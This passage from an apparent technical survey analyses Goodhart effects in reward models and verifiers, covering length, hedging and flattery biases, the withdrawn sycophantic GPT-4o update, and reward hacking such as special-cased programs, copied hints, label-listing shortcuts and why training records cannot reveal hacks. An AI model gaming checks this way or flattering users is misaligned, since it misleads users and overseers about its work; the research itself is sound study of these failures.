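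They also caution that extremal failures tend to involve a sharp change with little or no warning, and that weak optimization may show no sign of trouble. This fits a change of regime better than model insufficiency. In the length example, going from 100 to 200 words adds 2.5 points of quality, the next hundred adds 1.5 and the one after that adds 0.5, so a developer who tracked quality would see the gains shrinking well before the decline. Demski and Garrabrant also suggest a rough order in which the mechanisms appear as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial.

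The comparison is clear only if the range is clearly defined. With one feature, such as length, 800 words is plainly outside a range of 100 to 300. But text has many features. If the training data contain long plain answers and short flattering ones, a long flattering answer is within the range on each feature but is still a new combination. Nearly every response is new in some such way, so the developer has to decide which features define the range before using the distinction to classify any real failure.

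### One curve with several causes

Extremal Goodhart is only one possible explanation when a goal rises and then falls, though researchers often treat this pattern as evidence of it. Heavy-tailed independent error would produce the same curve, and so would a limit of the kind Karwowski and colleagues describe. Since normal noise alone would not make quality fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline they observed to either a different kind of noise or another mechanism. They expect that extrapolation is mainly responsible, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish this. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence between error and quality as the explanation, but allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed error.

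One of Kwa and colleagues' experiments fits both the regressional and extremal labels. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often a response used the word "the". They then trained a small language model on the sum, with a KL penalty. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later, the responses contained a very high number of uses of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The regressional label fits because the error was designed to have a heavy tail. The extremal label also fits, because text made largely of "the" is far outside anything the starting model would normally write, and the same repetition that raises the score also lowers the quality.

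The definitions of regressional and extremal Goodhart also overlap. In the earlier example of the faulty grader, the error is independent, yet the most likely quality at each score follows Manheim and Garrabrant's regime model, with x = 0, y = −10 and a boundary at about 5.7.

Manheim and Garrabrant's classification even depends on what the designer assumed. If a proxy has an additional cause that the designer overlooked, they class the failure as regressional when that cause is distributed like the error the designer expected. Otherwise they class it as model insufficiency, a type of extremal failure. By that rule, heavy-tailed error would be extremal for a designer who had assumed normal error and regressional for one who had expected heavy tails, although the signal and the responses would be identical.

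The responses are better evidence of what caused the decline than the curve is. If the cause was extrapolation, the overrated responses should share some feature that was rare or absent in the proxy's training data, such as extreme length, and the error should grow with that feature. If the cause was independent noise, they should look much like the other responses.

### Two readings of "extreme"

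Manheim and Garrabrant describe extremal Goodhart in two ways that are easy to take as equivalent. Their overview refers to a region where old relationships no longer hold, and their fuller definition refers to worlds in which the proxy takes an extreme value. The first description is about an unfamiliar kind of response, whatever its score, while the second is about how high the score is.

With a graded score, the two senses of "extreme" usually coincide, because the highest scores tend to go to responses unlike any in the training data. The 800-word answer is extreme in both senses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that a reward model gave nonsensical text an average score above 30, compared with 17.48 for reference answers from GPT-5. Cutting the same text from 2,048 tokens to 1,792 lowered its average score to about 7.

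However, unfamiliar text doesn't always score so highly. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that another reward model would rate highly. The best sequence scored only 2.2, compared with 0.3 for a Llama model's usual output, even though the Llama model would generate that sequence with a probability of about e^−1340.

The two readings diverge completely when the verifier is pass/fail. A special-cased program gets the same score of 1 as a correct one, so no boundary on the score, like the one in the regime model, can separate them. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the collapse they derive from heavy-tailed error, but a pass/fail reward is already bounded and special-cased programs still pass.

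Special-casing counts as extremal only if it produces programs that are unfamiliar relative to some reference population. For a learned reward model, that population is the comparisons it was trained on. A test suite has no training data, so the nearest equivalent is the set of programs its author had in mind, presumably honest attempts at the task. Three tests of a list function are fairly good evidence that an honest attempt works, but almost no evidence about a program written to pass those three tests. By that standard, special-casing lies outside the range where the measure held. But if the starting model already special-cases some of its programs, those programs belong to the population from which training selects, and special-casing counts as regressional.

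## Length, flattery and confident tone in learned reward models

If soft gaming is regressional, the errors of learned reward models should behave like noise, and quality should change in one of the ways that noise allows. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, published in 2022 by three researchers at OpenAI. They tracked quality as they optimized harder against a reward model, and interpreted the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms.

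### A reward model in place of the raters

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each pair of responses, the one this gold model scored higher counted as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

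They shifted the scores so that the starting model averaged 0. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward R closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, so the later results were a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

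Both formulas describe a gold reward that rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to 0 when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Only a fall in the gold reward below its starting level of 0 rules out independent error, and Gao and colleagues don't discuss whether this happened. Their formula implies that best-of-n would rarely produce such a fall. A curve would have to peak by about n = 32 to return to 0 within 60,000 samples, and one that peaked at n = 150 would need about 26 million. Gao and colleagues write that β leads to an unbounded loss in the limit, but this extrapolates the formula far beyond the data.

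### What α and β measure

The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d under both methods. In the model with independent normal error, the gold reward is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so it should also grow in proportion to d, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

Normally distributed noise can't produce the later decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extrapolation. They therefore expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β.

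Suppose the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.1. At d = 3, or 9 nats, the proxy score is 3 and the gold reward is 1.2. On this reading, regressional Goodhart accounts for 0.9 of the 1.8-point gap and extremal Goodhart for the other 0.9.

But the two constants don't separate the two mechanisms. Heavy-tailed independent error bends the curve and so would contribute to β, even though it is regressional. A steady bias toward length can lower the slope and so would contribute to the gap in α, even though it isn't noise. Gao and colleagues say that causal Goodhart would look like regressional Goodhart in their data. The slope of the proxy score is also uncertain, because they found no satisfactory formula for it and a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly.

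The extremal reading of β has some support, because β shrinks smoothly as the proxy model gets larger, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a steady gain in robustness. However, the βd² term reduces the gold reward from the start, whereas a change of regime would leave the relation between proxy and gold reward intact up to some boundary. Averaging over many prompts could hide sharp breaks on individual ones. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy model and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy model and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was back up to 0.55.

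The tornado answer is wrong, and its high proxy score seems to have little to do with flattery or tone. There is a more basic problem with using the curves as evidence about soft gaming. The gold model both supplies the labels and measures quality, so anything it overvalues counts as quality. If human raters reward flattery more than they should, a gold model trained on their ratings may do the same, and the error would not appear in the curves. Gao and colleagues call the omission of such errors the main limitation of their work.

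### Newer curves

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with recent models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters and its proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192.

They also derived a limit on the gain, assuming that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A KL budget of K nats restricts how strongly a policy can favour good responses, which caps the gain at σ√(2K). The data impose a second cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about any others, so it can't do better than the best relevant response among those 2M. Together,

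gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data cap from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. So 500 times the data raises the limit by only 37%.

The measured peaks grew about as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(log M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation, but a curve based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the √(log M) curve.

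In the theory, optimization stops helping even without heavy tails or unfamiliar responses, because the comparisons contain limited information. Once a policy has used that information, further optimization brings no gain. This limit alone implies a plateau rather than a decline, and the height of a peak doesn't show what happens after it.

Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. The peaks still grew in much the same way, though the fit was slightly worse. The researchers suggest that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. No number of comparisons would average out a rater's consistent preference for long answers.

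Not every recent experiment shows the gold score falling. *APLOT* (2025) introduces a new way of training reward models and tests it by best-of-n on 300 prompts, with a gold model of 27 billion parameters. The gold score rose across the entire range of n tested. This result is for the paper's own method, and the score could still fall at a larger n.

### A learned judge against program execution

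Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, ran best-of-n against a learned verifier and an execution-based verifier on the same tasks. Each task has a hidden four-step program, with steps chosen from six operations such as adding 1 or squaring. A candidate's gold reward is the fraction of eight input–output pairs it reproduces when run, and the execution verifier returns this fraction. The learned verifier is a ridge regression, a simple linear model, fitted to 1,000 random programs per task. It scores a program without running it, using the program's length and counts of single operations and adjacent pairs of operations.

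A single random program earned an average gold reward of 0.079. The program that the execution verifier picked from 2,048 samples earned 0.831. When the learned verifier picked, the gold reward peaked near 512 samples and then fell to 0.104, while the learned score kept rising.

The curve alone is compatible with heavy-tailed independent error, because 0.104 is still above 0.079, but the design of the experiment suggests a systematic bias instead. A linear score based on short fragments can't represent how four operations combine, so the verifier will consistently overrate some kinds of program, much as a reward model that has learned to count words overrates long answers.

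The decline also depended on the setting. In a larger version, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, the same kind of verifier reached 0.191 at n = 256 and plateaued, with 0.184 at n = 4,096, a difference within the margin of error. Results with a stronger learned verifier rose throughout, from 0.056 to 0.357.

Reddy and Karmakar used this larger version to test a prediction of the normal regressional model. If a verifier's score has correlation ρ with the gold reward, best-of-n should get a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect verifier. The weak verifier had a correlation of about 0.50 but achieved only 0.32 of the execution verifier's result.

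When language models judged real code without running it, the prediction was instead too low. With a correlation of only 0.12, the judges achieved 0.74 of the best available result at n = 32. This figure somewhat overstates their skill, because it appears to be a ratio of total rewards, and even a random choice would do fairly well on easy problems. A version of the prediction based on ranks was much more accurate for these judges, with a median error of about 4% on 21 problems, which makes sense because best-of-n uses only the ranking. In the synthetic tasks, even the rank version had a sizeable error, which Reddy and Karmakar attribute to structure in the verifier's mistakes.

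They report a much larger collapse under reinforcement learning. The gold reward fell by 90% while a fixed learned reward model's score climbed.

None of this shows that verifiers used in practice are safe from gaming. The execution verifier can't be wrong here because its output defines success. A real test suite checks only a few cases of a broader task, so a program may pass them without doing the task.

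### The tails of two open reward models

Heavy-tailed error could explain a decline without any bias, so it matters how heavy the tails of reward models are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

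Kwa and colleagues judged how heavy the tails were by comparing the sorted scores with those expected from normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which estimates tail heaviness from the largest values and should stabilize if the tail is heavy. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than the normal distribution and one outlier. They give more weight to the Llama texts because training starts from a model that writes sensible text.

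A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence from their automated search 1% of the time and otherwise wrote like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. In a heavy-tailed case, rare responses with enormous scores would raise the average with little KL divergence, which this sequence clearly doesn't do.

These measurements make catastrophic regressional Goodhart less likely for the two models, but they don't exclude it. A sample of 16,000 texts reveals little about responses that occur once in a million, and reinforcement learning can make such responses common. There are also more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, too many for any search to cover. The gibberish that scored above 30 on a different reward model shows that text unlike ordinary samples can get very high scores.

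Kwa and colleagues also measured the score, U, rather than the error, X. They argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in quality and error would otherwise have to cancel. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the error is independent of quality. If the error were both light-tailed and independent, quality should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues suggest that optimizing for high error may activate features of the reward model that people dislike, which would make error and quality dependent.

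### Why a preference for length is not noise

Length is a simple case of dependent error. Suppose that quality V and length L are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5 because good answers tend to include more detail. A biased reward model adds a bonus for length, so U = V + L and the error, L, is correlated with quality. A noisy reward model instead adds an independent normal error with the same variance. The expected results for the best of 1,000 answers are as follows.

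| Proxy | Quality of the selected answer | Length of the selected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality alone | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| Quality plus independent noise | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| Quality plus length | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The length bonus lowers quality less than independent noise of the same size would, because long answers tend to be good anyway. Optimizing even a perfect proxy makes answers longer, so growing length doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The bias shows when answers are much longer than others of the same quality, which doesn't happen with independent noise.

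Up to this point the bias looks mild and quality never falls, because best-of-n can choose only among answers in which length and quality keep their usual relation. Reinforcement learning, however, can teach a model to pad its answers. If an extra standard deviation of padding lowers quality by 0.2, it still raises the score by 0.8, so training will reward more padding even as the answers get worse. Wang and colleagues add that surface features like these are easier to produce than better reasoning.

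Reinforcement learning also amplifies bias more than noise because it combines the scores of many answers. Suppose a reward model overrates confident answers by 0.1 points each and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The bias is hard to notice on a single answer, but over 10,000 confident answers to different prompts it adds up to 1,000 points, while the random errors add up to on the order of 100. The model being trained can gain from the bias on every prompt by sounding confident. The random errors largely cancel unless training returns to the same prompts often enough for the model to exploit them individually.

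Best-of-n has no such averaging because it chooses separately for each prompt, so it picks up noise in full. The gold-model curves for best-of-n are therefore a poor guide to how much of a trained model's drift comes from noise.

### Biases in five current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *One Bias After Another*. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the DeBERTa network. At the time, the Llama-based Skywork model led the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

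Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of 171 words on average, and a wordy correct answer of 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. DeBERTa did no better than chance with the concise answers but usually scored the wordy ones above the wrong answer. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

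So whether optimization should make answers longer or shorter depends on the reward model. A developer could predict the direction from a test of this kind, but not from the label "regressional" alone.

The bias toward confidence was more uniform. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. They hold that a good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

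The flattery test used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. It measured how often the model favoured the suggested answer after a right or wrong suggestion was added to the user's message.

| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a right suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
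| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An unbiased model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The wrong suggestions clearly had a large effect, but a preference for agreement may not explain all of it. A simple bonus for agreeing would leave the second figure at 100%, since the models already had these questions right. It was only 89.3% for the Llama-based Skywork model, so mentioning an answer also seems to disturb the scores in other ways.

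Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the networks. A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the score from that. For length, they averaged the representations of wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with wordiness. For any new response with representation h, they replaced h with

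h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The rest of the model stayed the same.

The correction greatly reduced the length bias. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while the five models' average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each model chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

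A similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging. Afterwards, each model tended to score direct answers higher on questions it could answer and hedged answers higher on those it couldn't. A related correction for stated confidence was less dependable. It strengthened the link between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but weakened it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker version avoided this loss. Stated confidence apparently biased the scores but also carried some real information about whether the answer was correct.

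The correction failed for flattery because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Users are often right, so a reward model that ignores what they say loses some useful evidence.

These results are hard to reconcile with independent noise, which has no single direction that a few labelled examples can identify and a subtraction can remove. Flattery is even further from independence, because the reward model's error on flattering responses is hard to separate from its evidence of quality. Soft gaming is still regressional in the broad sense that selecting for a high score also selects for error. But this sense allows the error to depend on quality, in which case selection can make quality rise, level off or fall below where it started.

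Fein and colleagues tested reward models, mostly on questions with checkable answers, but didn't examine how far language models pick up these biases in training, which is an important gap. A reward model that favours a flattering wrong answer 24% of the time won't necessarily produce a language model that flatters at the same rate.

### The GPT-4o update as a deployed case

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The update added a reward based on users' ratings to the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. If users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, more ratings only measure that tendency more precisely.

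A small change in the mix of rewards could reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for a flattering answer and user ratings add 2w points, where w is the weight given to those ratings. The total effect is 2w − 1, so training slightly discourages flattery at w = 0.4 and encourages it at w = 0.6. This reversal doesn't require random error or flattering answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

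The gold-model curves show what happens when optimization increases against a fixed proxy. They don't describe this case well because OpenAI had changed the proxy. The episode fits an explanation based on biased ratings, but OpenAI had changed several other things at the same time, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

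## Special-cased outputs and edited tests under pass/fail verifiers

A special-cased program gets the same pass as one that solves the task, so hard gaming can be extremal only if training pushes the model toward unfamiliar responses. But wrong responses that the verifier accepts can come to make up most of the passes even if the model already gave them before training and the verifier never changes.

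### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Let s be the chance that a model's response to a task is an honest solution, and let h be the chance that it is an accepted error. If the verifier passes every honest solution, the hacked share among the passes is

h / (h + s)

Suppose h is 2% on every task.

| Honest solutions (s) | Accepted errors (h) | Pass rate | Hacked share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2% | 42% | 5% |
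| 2% | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% | 95% |

The hacked share of passes rises on harder tasks only because honest solutions get rarer. A developer who inspected the passes on easy tasks would find about 95% of them correct and might reasonably trust the verifier, even though about 95% of the passes on the hardest tasks would be wrong.

This resembles an extremal failure, but it is ordinary distribution shift if the developer, rather than optimization, brought in the harder tasks.

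On a single task, selection behaves much as the regressional model predicts, improving the goal but by far less than the proxy. Drawing 100 samples instead of one on the hardest task in the table raises the chance of finding a pass from 2.1% to 88%, and the chance of ending up with a correct response from 0.1% to 4.2%. The verifier's error is all-or-nothing, like the grader fault in the earlier example, and it depends on quality because only a wrong response can be wrongly accepted. Even so, selecting a pass can't lower the average quality as long as the verifier passes every honest solution.

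Averaging over tasks can make it look as if the model has learned to hack. Suppose half the tasks are like the first row of the table and half are like the last. Before training, most passes come from the easy tasks, and 9% of all passes are hacks. If optimization raises the pass rate to 100% on both kinds of task without changing the share of passes that are hacks on either kind, the overall share rises to 50%.

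### When training favours the hack

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can change the mix of passes on a single task. Moya and colleagues analyse how this happens in idealized training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They divide responses into correct, hacked and rejected, where "hacked" covers every incorrect response that passes, including an honest attempt with a bug the tests miss. Let p_G and p_H be the probabilities of correct and hacked responses. The pass rate is then p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of passes is q = p_H/p.

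Correctness equals p(1 − q), so a rising pass rate increases it and a rising hacked share reduces it. It falls when

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as passes shift toward hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass.

To find when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues use its log-odds, z = log(p_H/p_G). For each group of responses, let a be the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises this logarithm fastest. Then

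dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [ (a_H − a_G)·(a_G − a_N) + q‖a_H − a_G‖² ]

where N stands for rejected responses. The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. For example, if correct programs usually print their output in the required format and special-cased programs always do, learning the format could favour special-cased programs over correct ones. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task works against hacking.

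The other term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks make up a fraction q of the rewarded responses, so they contribute that fraction of the push on the parameters. If the gradients stay the same, a larger q pushes the model harder toward hacking. The condition applies only at a given moment, because the gradients change as the model does. It can be met without the model producing any new kind of response.

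### One response of each kind

The simplest case has one correct, one hacked and one rejected response to a single prompt. The model assigns them adjustable numbers θ_G, θ_H and θ_N, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p_H = e^(θ_H) / (e^(θ_G) + e^(θ_H) + e^(θ_N))

and similarly for the others. Raising θ_H increases p_H at the rate p_H(1 − p_H) and reduces p_G at the rate p_H·p_G. The pass rate therefore changes at the rate

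p_H(1 − p_H) − p_H·p_G = p_H(1 − p)

By the same calculation, the rate for θ_G is p_G(1 − p). Gradient training moves each number in proportion to its effect on the reward, and the log-odds of hacking are simply θ_H − θ_G, so

dz/dt = (1 − p)(p_H − p_G)

Whichever route to a pass is more common becomes even more common. In the general condition, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share q grows when it exceeds one half.

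Small differences at the start can therefore decide the outcome. Solving these equations for three starting points gives the following results.

| Correct and hacked at the start | Hacked share at the start | Hacked share at a 50% pass rate | Hacked share at a 99% pass rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% and 2% | 40% | 27% | 5% |
| 2% and 2% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% and 3% | 60% | 73% | 95% |

In the last row, the share of correct responses rises from 2% to about 15% when roughly three-quarters of responses pass, then falls to 5% when 99% pass. With unlimited training, it would approach zero. This happens even though the verifier and the three possible responses stay fixed.

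The rise in hacking would also look sudden, even without a change of regime. When half of the responses pass, hacked responses are increasing about 40 times as fast as they were at the start, so anyone watching the run would see very little hacking for a long time and then a great deal of it.

Moya and colleagues caution that the result comes from the softmax setup and that not every neural network follows this pattern. With many possible responses, whether a hack gains on correct responses depends on how common each individual response is. Suppose 40% of responses are correct, spread evenly over 100 different programs, and another 2% are all the same hack. Each correct program has a probability of 0.4%, so the hack gains on them even though correct programs are 20 times as common overall. However, a language model doesn't have a separate parameter for each program, so rewarding one correct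 program usually makes similar ones more likely too.

### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can tell from the record of a training run whether the accepted responses include errors, even if the record contains every prompt, response and reward, along with the model's parameters and gradients.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, every response that the verifier passes is correct, and in the second, some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both cases, so training makes the same updates and leaves the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same answer in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or misses the errors in the second.

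Knowing that errors exist isn't enough to identify which responses are wrong. For any accepted response, the monitor errs at least half the time under some possible assignment of correct and incorrect labels. No adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses, because two possible assignments can swap which responses are correct and which are hacks. An update that helps under one assignment then does harm under the other. Penalizing distance from the starting model has the same limitation.

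These are worst-case results about what someone can infer from the rewards without knowing anything about the task. A programmer who reads the special-cased list function can see at once that it is wrong, because she knows what the function should do.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted responses and using the verdicts during training. At each step, the method calculates the parameter change that would most reduce the audited hacks, then removes the part of that change that would affect the pass rate. The correction is −λ·P∇p_A, where p_A is the probability of the audited hacks, λ sets the strength, and P removes the component along the reward gradient. The correction does not change how fast the pass rate grows at that moment, so any reduction in hacks it causes comes with an equal gain in correct responses.

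The guarantee requires audits that cover all the hacks the model produces, though partial audits can work if the correction from the audited hacks points in roughly the right direction. The correction must also be strong enough to overcome the pressure toward hacking. The analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but real test suites sometimes reject them.

Moya and colleagues first tested the theory on decision problems with a single choice and an immediate reward. When the hacked share began at 10%, correctness and reward both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell for as long as they recorded it. So the turning point of one half in the softmax case doesn't hold in general, and correctness can fall even when hacks start as a minority.

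They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had the correct last two digits but was wrong earlier in the sequence, so copying the hint passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted response, 97.2% of test responses were correct, and when they audited one in four, 95.2% were.

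The last result is encouraging, but the setting was easy for auditors because there was one known exploit, which the researchers had planted and taught, and the audit labels were always right. The starting mixture was split equally. With one response of each kind, that split would have stayed equal, but the model collapsed almost entirely into hacking. Copying a hint works the same way on every prompt, which probably made it easier to learn than the replacement rules.

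### Exploits that work on one task or on all of them

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how much it matters whether an exploit works across prompts. They start with the optimal model under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of every passing response to a prompt by the same factor, so the share of those passing responses that are hacks doesn't change. Actual training may not reach this optimum, because it takes small steps on parameters that all prompts share and often uses little or no KL penalty.

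Their model had about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. Because only 100 two-digit answers were possible, the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the number of verifier errors fixed.

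Before reinforcement learning, the hacked share averaged about 13%. It fell to 2.5% when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer. When the same wrong answer passed on every prompt, it averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With triple the learning rate, the share in this second condition rose by 60 percentage points on average. When each prompt had its own copy of the model, the difference between the conditions disappeared.

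Shared parameters explain the difference. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, training makes that answer more likely on other prompts, and when the verifier rejects it, training makes it less likely. Roughly, training on the other prompts makes a wrong answer more likely if the share of its probability that falls on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the overall pass rate. A verifier's error count doesn't show whether this condition holds. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that the resulting accuracy differed by up to 38 points. However, they injected the errors in advance, and each was an exact string, so they didn't study how a model discovers an exploit or generalizes from one to another.

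The contrast could help explain some conflicting results with real code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, while the others used around 100 extra tests per task instead. Zhang chose the main comparisons before collecting the data.

The original tests overstated performance by 8.4 points, but the share of hacked solutions didn't grow over 400 training steps or in a follow-up twice as long. On unseen tasks, the model trained with the extra tests was only 0.2 points better. The model also made the same errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of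 0.80.

The errors in Zhang's study were mostly buggy attempts to solve the task, and the bugs differed from task to task. Of the 2,821 passing solutions that failed the extra tests, a review found only about 48% definitely wrong, partly because the extra tests are themselves faulty. These results therefore concern wrong solutions that the verifier accepted more than hard gaming. Li and colleagues suggest that an exploit such as editing the test file works on every task and so could become more common even if task-specific bugs don't, but they haven't tested this on large models.

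Reinforcement learning doesn't always find an available exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In separate fine-tuning tests, the GPT-OSS models did so much more readily.

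### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) measured hacking on 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels which ones are eastbound. The model must give a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only the labels, so a response that lists the eastbound trains without giving a rule passes.

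Helff and colleagues catch such responses by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same response again. A real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails, so they count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

The puzzles come in four difficulty tiers of 250 each. For two of the models, the published counts give these approximate hacked shares.

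| Model and tier | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Hacked share | Shortcuts per unsolved puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini (high effort), medium | 74% | 23 | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini (high effort), hard | 44% | 59 | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-5 nano, easy | 74% | 37 | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | 12% | 147 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5 nano, hard | 3% | 184 | 96% | 76% |

The hacked share rises steeply with difficulty, as the formula predicts, but h isn't constant. For GPT-5 nano, h rises from 15% of puzzles in the easy tier to 74% in the hard tier. The last column changes much less, which suggests that the model often falls back on a shortcut when it fails to find a rule. If the chance of doing so is f, then h = f(1 − s). With f = 57% from the easy tier and s = 3% in the hard tier, the predicted hacked share in the hard tier is 95%, close to the observed 96%. Helff and colleagues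 also interpret the shortcuts as a fallback, and Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which special-cased tests mostly after honest attempts had failed, fits this pattern.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain how often models use shortcuts. The full GPT-5 model solved 50% of the hard puzzles, only slightly more than GPT-5 mini's 44%, but it used a shortcut on one of them, while GPT-5 mini did so on 59.

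With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini hacked a larger share of puzzles but also solved more of them properly. As effort went from low to medium to high, its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 83 in the published counts, and the share of hard puzzles it solved properly rose from 8% to 23% to 44%.

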